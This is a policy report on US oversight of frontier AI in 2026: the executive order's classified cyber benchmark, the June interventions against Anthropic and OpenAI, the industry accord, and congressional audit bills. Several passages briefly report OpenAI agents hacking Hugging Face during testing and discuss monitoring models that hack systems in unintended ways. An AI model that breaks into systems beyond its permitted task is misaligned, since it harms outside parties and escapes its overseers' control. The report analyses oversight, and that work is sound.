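Until the spring of 2026, Trump had mostly been removing rules on AI. He repealed Biden's executive order on AI, then signed one against state AI laws in December 2025. He reportedly changed course because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that in April became the first to complete the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic warned that malicious hackers could exploit the model's skill at finding software flaws, and it gave access only to approved partners.

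According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Across about 50 partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws that the software's makers had not known about. This work helped defenders, but an attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws.

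Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks as saying on a podcast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to Washington in April, told officials he had created a "cyber weapon" and got everyone worried. Sacks added that "there was some truth to it". This concession is more credible than Anthropic's warning because Sacks was trying to keep oversight light.

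Trump was due to sign a stronger draft of the executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it (Fortune, 2026).

### What the order asks for

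The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which deals with testing, gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
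3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than its public release. News reports often count from the public release instead. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and sell it to everybody on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, about two months before the public. The order does not make clear when the 30 days should start if a developer has no trusted partners and releases the model to everyone at once.

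The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because it deceives its overseers. The order also sets no consequence for a high score. A covered model does not pass or fail, and its developer does not have to delay its release or fix anything.

To protect developers, the government's access to their models is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure. To protect its tests, the government classifies the benchmark and shares assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn exactly how its model did. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could also attract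 attackers.

Section 3 ends by assuring the industry that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This assurance only limits what officials can do under that section. Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days later.

### Which agency does what

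The US institute does not appear in the order. The tasks in section 3 fall to these officials and agencies:

- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the benchmark and the framework.
- The NSA's director decides on the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Defense Department.
- The director of NIST is one of several officials whom the lead agencies consult on the design. He is not on the list for the threshold.

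The Treasury is a plausible choice to lead this work because Mythos had alarmed Wall Street as well as Washington. Section 2 of the order also gives the Treasury a related job, running a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate to find and fix software flaws.

The agencies could still bring in the institute, since the order directs them to coordinate with others "as appropriate". The institute also keeps its own access agreements with developers, which it expanded in May. These also cover biological and chemical risks. A developer could therefore have the same model in two government testing programmes, one where the NSA sets the threshold and another where the institute tests for a wider range of dangers. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order did not settle who should do the technical work and provided no new money.

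### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, before the framework was in place, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, while Fable 5 remained offline, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

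On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the group had about 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Altman said publicly that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like the government picking the customers.

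This is the clearest known case of the US government delaying a model's general release, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of testing. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, but neither side has said that a poor result on a government test led to the request, and OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold.

People with very different views on regulation objected to how officials had acted. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry believed there was a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that campaigns for AI safety, thought the government should be able to recall a dangerous model but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Companies were unsure which part of the government to deal with, because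 the request to OpenAI had come from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department.

### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete and had met its 1 August deadline. The official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, but the framework is not. The official explained that "unclassified" did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

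Representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House the next day to review the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft but had not seen the details of the finished version before the meeting. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to work partly from memory.

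Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to the news site Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, meaning the developer keeps the weights to itself. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security, but neither phrase is clearly defined. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part and encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

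That last request makes sense for measurement, since results from an early version may not hold for the product. It also means the government sees the model when the developer has the least time to change it.

The exemption for open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a test before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that open models strengthen competition and help defenders, and that restrictions would leave the market to a few companies with closed models. But a voluntary test would not restrict anyone, so their argument is a better case against licensing than against testing. The exemption does little harm while open models lag behind closed ones, though in July the US institute rated the hacking ability of the open-weight GLM-5.2 equal to that of a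 closed model only four months older.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on accidents that their models cause before release. The issue had become urgent in July, when agents from OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. One source summed up the US framework's official definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean", and companies still had basic questions about which models counted, who would review them and how to approach the government.

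Secrecy also makes it harder for new companies to join. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a concern in the industry that firms that officials never briefed may decline a review because they know too little about it. Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event about the framework in August. But the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). By early December, no results seem to have become public, so outsiders cannot tell how many models the framework has covered or whether any of them changed as a result.

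### The one-page accord

The accord of 29 September concerns companies' internal practices. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD, Palantir executives and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft had, however, agreed in May to let the US institute test its models.

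Each signatory promised four layers of controls and audits, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
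2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described it as self-policing.

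The layers make sense because someone else checks each group's work. The accord is also broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats and applies during training as well as use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, which showed that models can do damage outside the company even before release.

### What the accord leaves to the companies

Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord does not define independence, require accreditation or limit how much other business the auditor may do with its client. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI audits, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord. Her article in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) carried the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" It is a good question, though her firm would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

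The criteria are a bigger problem, because under the accord an auditor who assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" is judging them against the company's own intentions. Suppose a developer's policy is to have staff review one in every thousand alarms from its monitoring system. An auditor could confirm that staff did this and report that the control operates as intended, even if the other 999 alarms included a break-in. To conclude that the control was too weak, the auditor would need an outside standard, which the accord leaves for the companies to write.

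The audit reports go to the board committee, and the signatories did not promise to publish them or send them to the government. The accord does not specify how often audits should take place. Hindustan Times notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable. The signatories also did not agree to announce a breach or to expel a company that commits one.

### Deadlines, but no auditor yet

The companies met officials of the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December to set deadlines. According to the White House statement, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by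 then to review compliance.

These dates make the accord more concrete, but the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so the companies will be hiring people to check controls before they have settled what controls are adequate. The statement named no auditor, and no audit report under the accord seems to have appeared by early December. Only ten weeks had passed since the signing, so this doesn't prove bad faith. A better test will be whether the companies name their auditors in January and say what the auditors may examine.

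The table compares the two arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Framework under the June order | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers of closed models with advanced hacking ability | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI |
| Risks covered | Cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that get into systems in unintended ways |
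| Who examines | Officials from several agencies | An internal team and an external auditor the company chooses |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | During training and use, at no fixed interval |
| Criteria | A classified benchmark and threshold | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| Who gets the results | The government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The company's board committee |
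| Public text | The order, but not the framework | The accord |
| Penalty for declining or for a breach | None | None |

### Quick cooperation and the developer who declines

The best argument for voluntary terms is speed. Officials wrote the framework in 60 days with comments from three leading developers, and six companies accepted the accord on the day of the meeting. Britain, by comparison, had still not introduced the law Labour promised in 2024. If models' hacking ability jumps as suddenly as it did with Mythos, having a weak process in place may be more useful than waiting for a strong one to pass. Officials can also revise a voluntary framework in weeks when the tests become too easy. BGR called the framework "a workable starting point", which seems fair.

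The speed of agreement, however, is a poor guide to what the companies agreed to. They accepted the accord quickly at least partly because it lets them choose the auditor and write the standards. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the order could leave gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The exemption for open models has already narrowed the criteria. Making tests mandatory would take an act of Congress, which is discussing several bills.

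Another criticism is that the framework is voluntary only in name. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described it as a system of soft compliance. She argued that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, the company cannot realistically refuse. Her comments appear in the Chinese business news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Conner goes further and calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

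The events of June support Ji's view. Anthropic lost the use of two products within days of introducing them, and OpenAI accepted limits that it openly disliked. A large American developer that turned down a review would have to wonder whether an export-control order might follow. But this pressure depends on officials noticing a company and deciding to act, and on powers that Congress did not design for this purpose. It doesn't assure a cooperative company that it will be left alone, and it has little effect on small developers unknown to officials.

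Even a developer that has cooperated can later withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute. Under the June order, Anthropic could also withhold a model from the NSA, though it would probably hesitate after its experience with the Commerce Department.

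## What role would the proposed audit schemes give to government institutes?

Under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditor, and the companies write the standards together. Several bills in Congress would put someone else in charge. Some would have the US institute test models or license private auditors, while others would give the work to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department or an official in a new post. None of the bills described here seems to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, and any that have not become law will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

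### Could the institute certify models itself?

If the institute offered developers a voluntary certificate for the security and reliability of their models, its staff, who now only report measurements, would have to set criteria and pass or fail each model.

Developers would also need a reason to apply, and Congress could offer them several:

- **Procurement.** Federal agencies could buy only certified models. The institute already advises the government's main purchasing agency, so this might need little new law.
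- **Safe harbour.** Courts could presume that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care. This could be worth a lot to the developer, but it would hurt victims if the certificate was wrong, since suing the government over a mistaken certificate would probably be hard.
- **Relief from state law.** Congress could exempt certified developers from state rules on audits and safety reports. The exemption would appeal only to companies that those rules cover.

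OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would make meeting safety requirements a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this "procurement gate", like the blueprint's audits and risk evaluations, relies on methods that do not yet exist. The objection is even stronger against a certificate, because a certificate without a sound pass mark is likely to mislead the buyer. A measurement can be useful before anyone has agreed on a pass mark.

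On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law on a similar subject for comment. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the institute support voluntary standards for the "security and reliability" of advanced AI and work with industry on reliability. But the 27 duties it lists for the institute's director do not include certifying models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would override for three years state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, whether or not a developer had passed an audit.

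The think tank Third Way would go further and make vetting compulsory. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says either the institute or licensed private organisations could do the vetting, and argues that both options depend on a properly funded institute. It puts the institute's budget at $15 million (AP reported $10 million) and considers this too little to assess models systematically.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would keep the institute's role as a tester. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it in the House in late August. MeriTalk reported that the institute would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Federal evaluators would have to test for this ability before a model's release and could ask developers for internal figures, such as how much work their systems complete without human review.

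This would settle whether self-improving AI counts as a "demonstrable" risk, which the 2025 mandate left unclear. But Harrigan's office said that participation in the tests would remain voluntary. A developer that disliked the new questions could leave the testing programme, and every extra demand makes leaving a little more attractive.

### Writing criteria for other examiners

Under the VET AI Act, a Senate bill, NIST would write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, and others would do the checking. The text on congress.wiki defines "external artificial intelligence assurance" as an independent and impartial evaluation. It also defines deployers as organisations that operate an AI system for themselves or for others, so the guidelines could be as useful to a hospital or a bank as to a frontier developer. The bill defines its "Director" as the head of NIST rather than the head of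 the AI safety institute, though the Director could presumably delegate the work.

Setting audit criteria is probably the least controversial role proposed, and it suits a standards agency. It is also necessary, because without criteria an auditor can only check whether a developer kept its own promises. But good criteria are technically difficult to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. NIST can write guidelines despite this uncertainty, but they would be voluntary, and careless developers would be the most likely to ignore them.

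### The June draft: the institute licenses the auditors

In Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the institute would supervise private auditors, called independent verification organizations (verifiers for short). Every developer that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year would have to hire one and undergo an audit every six months.

The verifier would check whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its own published safety framework, which explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It would also judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were good enough. Under the White House Accord, an auditor checks only whether controls are "operating as intended".

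The institute would have the following part in this:

1. An organisation applies for a licence and submits a plan of the tests, measurements and audit methods it proposes to use.
2. The institute decides whether the applicant is independent of the AI industry and whether every element of the plan is adequate.
3. The licensed verifier examines the developer and reports to the institute.
4. The institute reviews the report and can demand another audit or refer the matter to the Attorney General.
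5. If the verifier loses its independence, departs from its plan or lets its methods become obsolete, the institute must revoke its licence.

Under this scheme, the applicant proposes the tests and the government decides whether they are adequate, whereas auditors in a mature industry apply an existing standard. The sponsors kept this approach in their later bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends it because it avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law while the technology is still changing. Verifiers could also compete to devise better tests, but they might compete to be lenient instead, since the developer chooses among them. The institute would have to notice if developers were all choosing the most lenient verifier.

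The legal standard also leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in certain ways, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The developer has reduced the risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both.

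Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, which is an average loss of $10 billion. If a verifier only compares the average loss with the benefits, the model passes if it brings $50 billion in benefits and fails if it brings $5 billion, even though it is equally dangerous in both cases. The draft does not require this method, and a verifier could give more weight to very large losses. But two honest verifiers could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability, the damage or the benefits, so the verdict might depend on which one the developer hired.

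Some in the industry objected to the audits themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about an "aggressive auditing regime" and the data developers would have to share. Safety groups mostly objected to the limits on state law. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called those limits a "generational mistake" that would stop states from dealing with new harms.

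### The FRONTIER Act: similar auditors, but no institute

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the June draft. The bill keeps the licensed verifiers but drops the workforce and research provisions and the clause that would have established the institute in law. It does not mention the institute. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. This official could ask the institute for help, since both would be in the Commerce Department, but would not have to.

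The bill sorts developers by size, measured over the previous three years:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with it |
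| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

A company with $6 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI spending would therefore have to show that it followed its framework, but no licensed verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough. The framework would, however, have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. The auditor who checks compliance would need proven competence but not a licence. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

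The sponsors present the spending thresholds as protection for small companies. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says they let smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape. But spending is only a rough guide to danger, because a cheaply trained model may also be capable of a serious cyberattack.

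A verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If the report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to explain how it would fix any problems. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether the fixes were adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send the government its response and publish the report with any sensitive details removed. Sending the report to both at once is a good idea because the developer can't negotiate a softer version before officials see it.

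If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. A longer order would need a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable on fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in court. Neither the institute nor the Under Secretary could issue or block such an order, although the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary.

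The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law are narrower than the June draft's but have no expiry date. They cover outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of these limits.

The *FRONTIER Act* has six sponsors, three from each party, and is waiting in committee (LegiScan, 2026). Its future now depends partly on the November elections, which gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require audits and disclosures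 when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### Giving the job to another agency

Two further bills would have other parts of the government examine the models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write rules defining which models the bill covers, and developers would have to give the NSA access to those models before releasing them and again after substantially modifying them. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

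The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This rule protects developers from indefinite delay, but if the reviewer is understaffed, a dangerous model could be released without anyone having decided that it was safe.

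A 2025 bill would instead give testing to the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that releasing a covered model, even as open source, would be illegal unless the developer complied with the testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The department would try to break models' safeguards and, where feasible, arrange independent assessments.

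The table compares the five proposals from 2026 or still under discussion that give the clearest picture of the institute's possible role.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who examines | Voluntary? | Task for the US institute | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Licensed private verifiers | No | License and supervise verifiers, test models, write voluntary standards | Discussion draft; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
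| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for bigger ones | Independent auditors and, for the biggest, licensed verifiers | No | None named | In committee; Trahan reportedly rewriting it |
| VET AI Act | Developers and deployers of AI systems | Independent assessors | Yes | None named; NIST writes guidelines | Introduced in the Senate; later progress unconfirmed |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Frontier developers that take part in federal testing | Federal evaluators | Yes | Track AI systems' ability to do AI research | Introduced in the House in August; later progress unconfirmed |
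| American AI Security Act | Developers of models that the Commerce Department defines | The NSA | No | None reported | In committee since November |

### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

Even a licensed verifier has a reason to please the developer that hired it. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal body in September 2026 called the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse. It would set minimum standards for auditing firms and accredit those that met them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to companies.

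The assignment rule is the most original part. In financial auditing, which the federation cites as a model, an independent board oversees auditors, but companies still choose their own. Under the clearinghouse, a developer could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and an auditor would not risk losing its next contract with that developer by being strict. Preventing whoever pays for an audit from choosing the auditor should help if auditors favour those who hire them, though the evidence that they do comes mostly from other industries.

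The fees could also help new firms enter a small market. A new auditor must hire expensive specialists before it has any clients, and its likely clients are a handful of developers. Money from a shared source would make it less dependent on any one developer.

The fees are optional. If developers can leave when they dislike the auditor they are assigned, the clearinghouse has to keep them happy, which is the problem it was meant to solve. Procurement rules or a safe harbour could give them a reason to stay. An official who assigns auditors could also send the harshest one to a company that had annoyed the White House. Choosing at random from qualified auditors without conflicts of interest would make this harder, although officials would still decide who was qualified.

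The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so the government should oversee private auditors instead of doing all the checking itself. This is a good reason to keep many of the experts outside government, but a weaker reason to trust the clearinghouse, which would also be a federal body.

### What OpenAI has endorsed

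OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits but has not so far supported the whole FRONTIER Act. In its June blueprint, quoted by longform.social, OpenAI said large developers should "annually retain an independent third party" to check compliance with federal safety requirements. On 9 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* then reported that Lehane had backed the bill's independent audits at a meeting with members of Congress. CBS called this the company's first support for a federal mandate on third-party assessment, which overlooks the blueprint. The company did go further this time, because the blueprint asked only for an audit of compliance, while the bill's verifiers would also judge whether a developer's safety measures were good enough.

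A spokesperson told CBS that OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill. CBS does not report the company's view of the emergency orders, which would affect its business far more than an audit would. The company's support is still evidence that at least one major developer thinks it could accept outside judgment of its safeguards. Having a single federal rule in place of several state ones probably attracts OpenAI more than imposing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, because licensed verifiers would examine only the biggest spenders.

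### Who has enough people?

Certifying every frontier model would take far more staff than the US institute has. If ten developers each released four new or substantially changed models a year, the institute would have 40 models to assess. It took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. At that rate, 40 assessments would take 880 days, so three teams would have to work almost all year round. Those assessments would not include inspecting developers' security or interviewing their staff.

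A licensing office would have fewer cases, perhaps five or six verifiers instead of 40 models, and the developers would pay for the audits. This is the best practical argument for private verifiers. Fathom, an organisation that has spent two years developing the idea, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that support for independent verification is converging. But the licensing office could not rely on lawyers and clerks alone, because officials need to understand a verifier's tests about as well as the verifier does to decide whether they can detect a catastrophic risk. An institute that stopped testing models would gradually lose this knowledge.

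Private verifiers may also be short of people. The June draft gave developers one year from enactment to hire a verifier, even though the institute would first have to write the rules and issue licences. Under the FRONTIER Act, the time limit begins only when a licensed verifier has room for a client. The act also requires an annual report to Congress on the market, apparently because a shortage is expected. Each licence could also specify how deep an examination the verifier can carry out, perhaps using the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

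### Secrets that private auditors cannot see

Gottheimer says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about weapons, where judging a model's answer can require secret knowledge. The government could grant clearances to verifiers' staff, but the FRONTIER Act contains no procedure for doing so, and clearances can take a long time.

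Much of an audit does not need secret knowledge. Private verifiers can check who has access to a model's weights, whether staff investigate alarms and whether the developer fixed the flaws it promised to fix. A sensible division would have cleared officials test the few capabilities that can't be tested without secret knowledge, and private verifiers examine the company. The verifiers would then need at least an unclassified summary of the government's results, because without one they might approve safeguards designed for a much weaker model.

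None of this clearly favors the US institute, which is allowed to lead only unclassified evaluations but can draw on cleared experts from other agencies. The NSA has more experience handling secrets but publishes much less, so a scheme that relied on it alone might serve the government well but leave customers with almost no information.

### Who pays when the auditor is wrong?

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed its legal obligations and the government's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Developers would get no similar protection for passing an assessment.

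One argument for limiting verifiers' liability is that competent firms might otherwise refuse the work or be unable to buy insurance, since a verifier might earn a few million dollars from a client whose model could do billions of dollars' worth of damage. Leaving the developer exposed to lawsuits gives it a reason to do more than the verifier demands.

The protection seems too broad, though. A merely careless verifier would pay nothing to the victims, even if its mistake was obvious. The main remaining threat is losing its licence. The bill requires the government to revoke the licence if a model the verifier approved proves inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the failure and recommended a fix that the developer did not make. So the immunity makes sense only if the licensing office is willing to act. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance up to a fixed sum, would give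 verifiers a second reason to be careful without requiring them to insure against every disaster.

### Advising a developer and judging it

Developers show the institutes unfinished models partly because the testers cannot penalise them, and they might show less if the same testers later certified the models. The testers would also be judging repairs they had suggested themselves. Once a certificate carried the institute's name, its staff might be reluctant to admit that the model had become unsafe.

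The June draft does not resolve this conflict. It would have the institute work with industry on reliability and also license verifiers, review their reports and refer cases for prosecution. To reassure companies, it would bar any government from regulating them on the basis of information they give the institute under its listed duties. But those duties include receiving and acting on audit reports. A developer's lawyer could argue that the protection covers the reports too. If that argument succeeded, the institute would be unable to act on the worst findings. Congress would have to rewrite the clause to separate voluntary tests from compulsory audits.

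The FRONTIER Act moves the licences to an Under Secretary, which leaves the institute free to advise. British MPs similarly want a regulator separate from the UK institute. The licensing office would need its own experts, who are scarce, but it would probably need fewer if the two offices shared their methods but not developers' confidential test results.

### Exposure to political pressure

If the institute issued certificates itself, the White House could decide with a phone call whether a company was able to sell to the government. Private verifiers would reduce this risk, since officials would have to pressure several organisations instead of one, but would not remove it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who can grant or revoke a verifier's licence, so a verifier might hesitate to criticise a company with friends in the administration or to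 approve one without them.

The bill does more to control emergency powers. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure, which requires written reasons, a hearing and notice to Congress. This looks like a response to the improvised interventions of June 2026. But it might not have stopped the export-control order against Anthropic if officials had justified that order by the danger of foreign access instead of an imminent catastrophe.

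Another way to reduce political control is to put oversight in a private body that the industry funds, usually modelled on FINRA, the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. A president might have less power to direct such a body, but its members might have more influence over it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that industry funding raises immediate concerns about independence, and that such proposals leave open whether developers must grant access and how the body would handle classified findings.

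### Legal safeguards for a government institute

The June draft would establish the institute in statute, making it harder to close the institute or change its duties by press release. It would also restore work on authenticating AI-generated content and cooperation with foreign counterparts, both dropped from the institute's task list in 2025. The director would be entitled to join White House discussions of AI policy and send recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

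But the section on the institute would expire after three years, and a future administration could treat the expiry as permission to close it. Congress could instead keep the institute and let only the auditing rules expire. That would still prompt it to revisit rules for a fast-changing technology, which is the usual argument for an expiry date.

Under the June draft, the Secretary would appoint the institute's director. The draft does not give the director a fixed term, and its section on the institute does not limit the Secretary's power to dismiss the director. A director with a fixed term would be better placed to publish an unwelcome finding. The omission is serious because the institute had three leaders within a few months in 2026.

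There are two objections to a fixed term. The first is that voters cannot remove a bad director themselves, so the officials they elect should be able to. The second is that a court might not uphold it. The Federation of American Scientists cites *Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, as a new constraint on agencies' independence. Congress may have more freedom to protect a lower-ranking official, but a court could still strike down that protection. A weaker rule, requiring the Secretary to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal, would be easier to defend and would still make it difficult to remove a director quietly.

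Protected funding would prevent an administration or Congress from punishing the institute through its budget. The June draft authorises $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, about ten times the budget AP reported, but Congress would still have to vote to provide the money. The draft also creates a separate account for fees from verifiers and large developers, which offers stronger protection because the institute could spend the fees without another vote.

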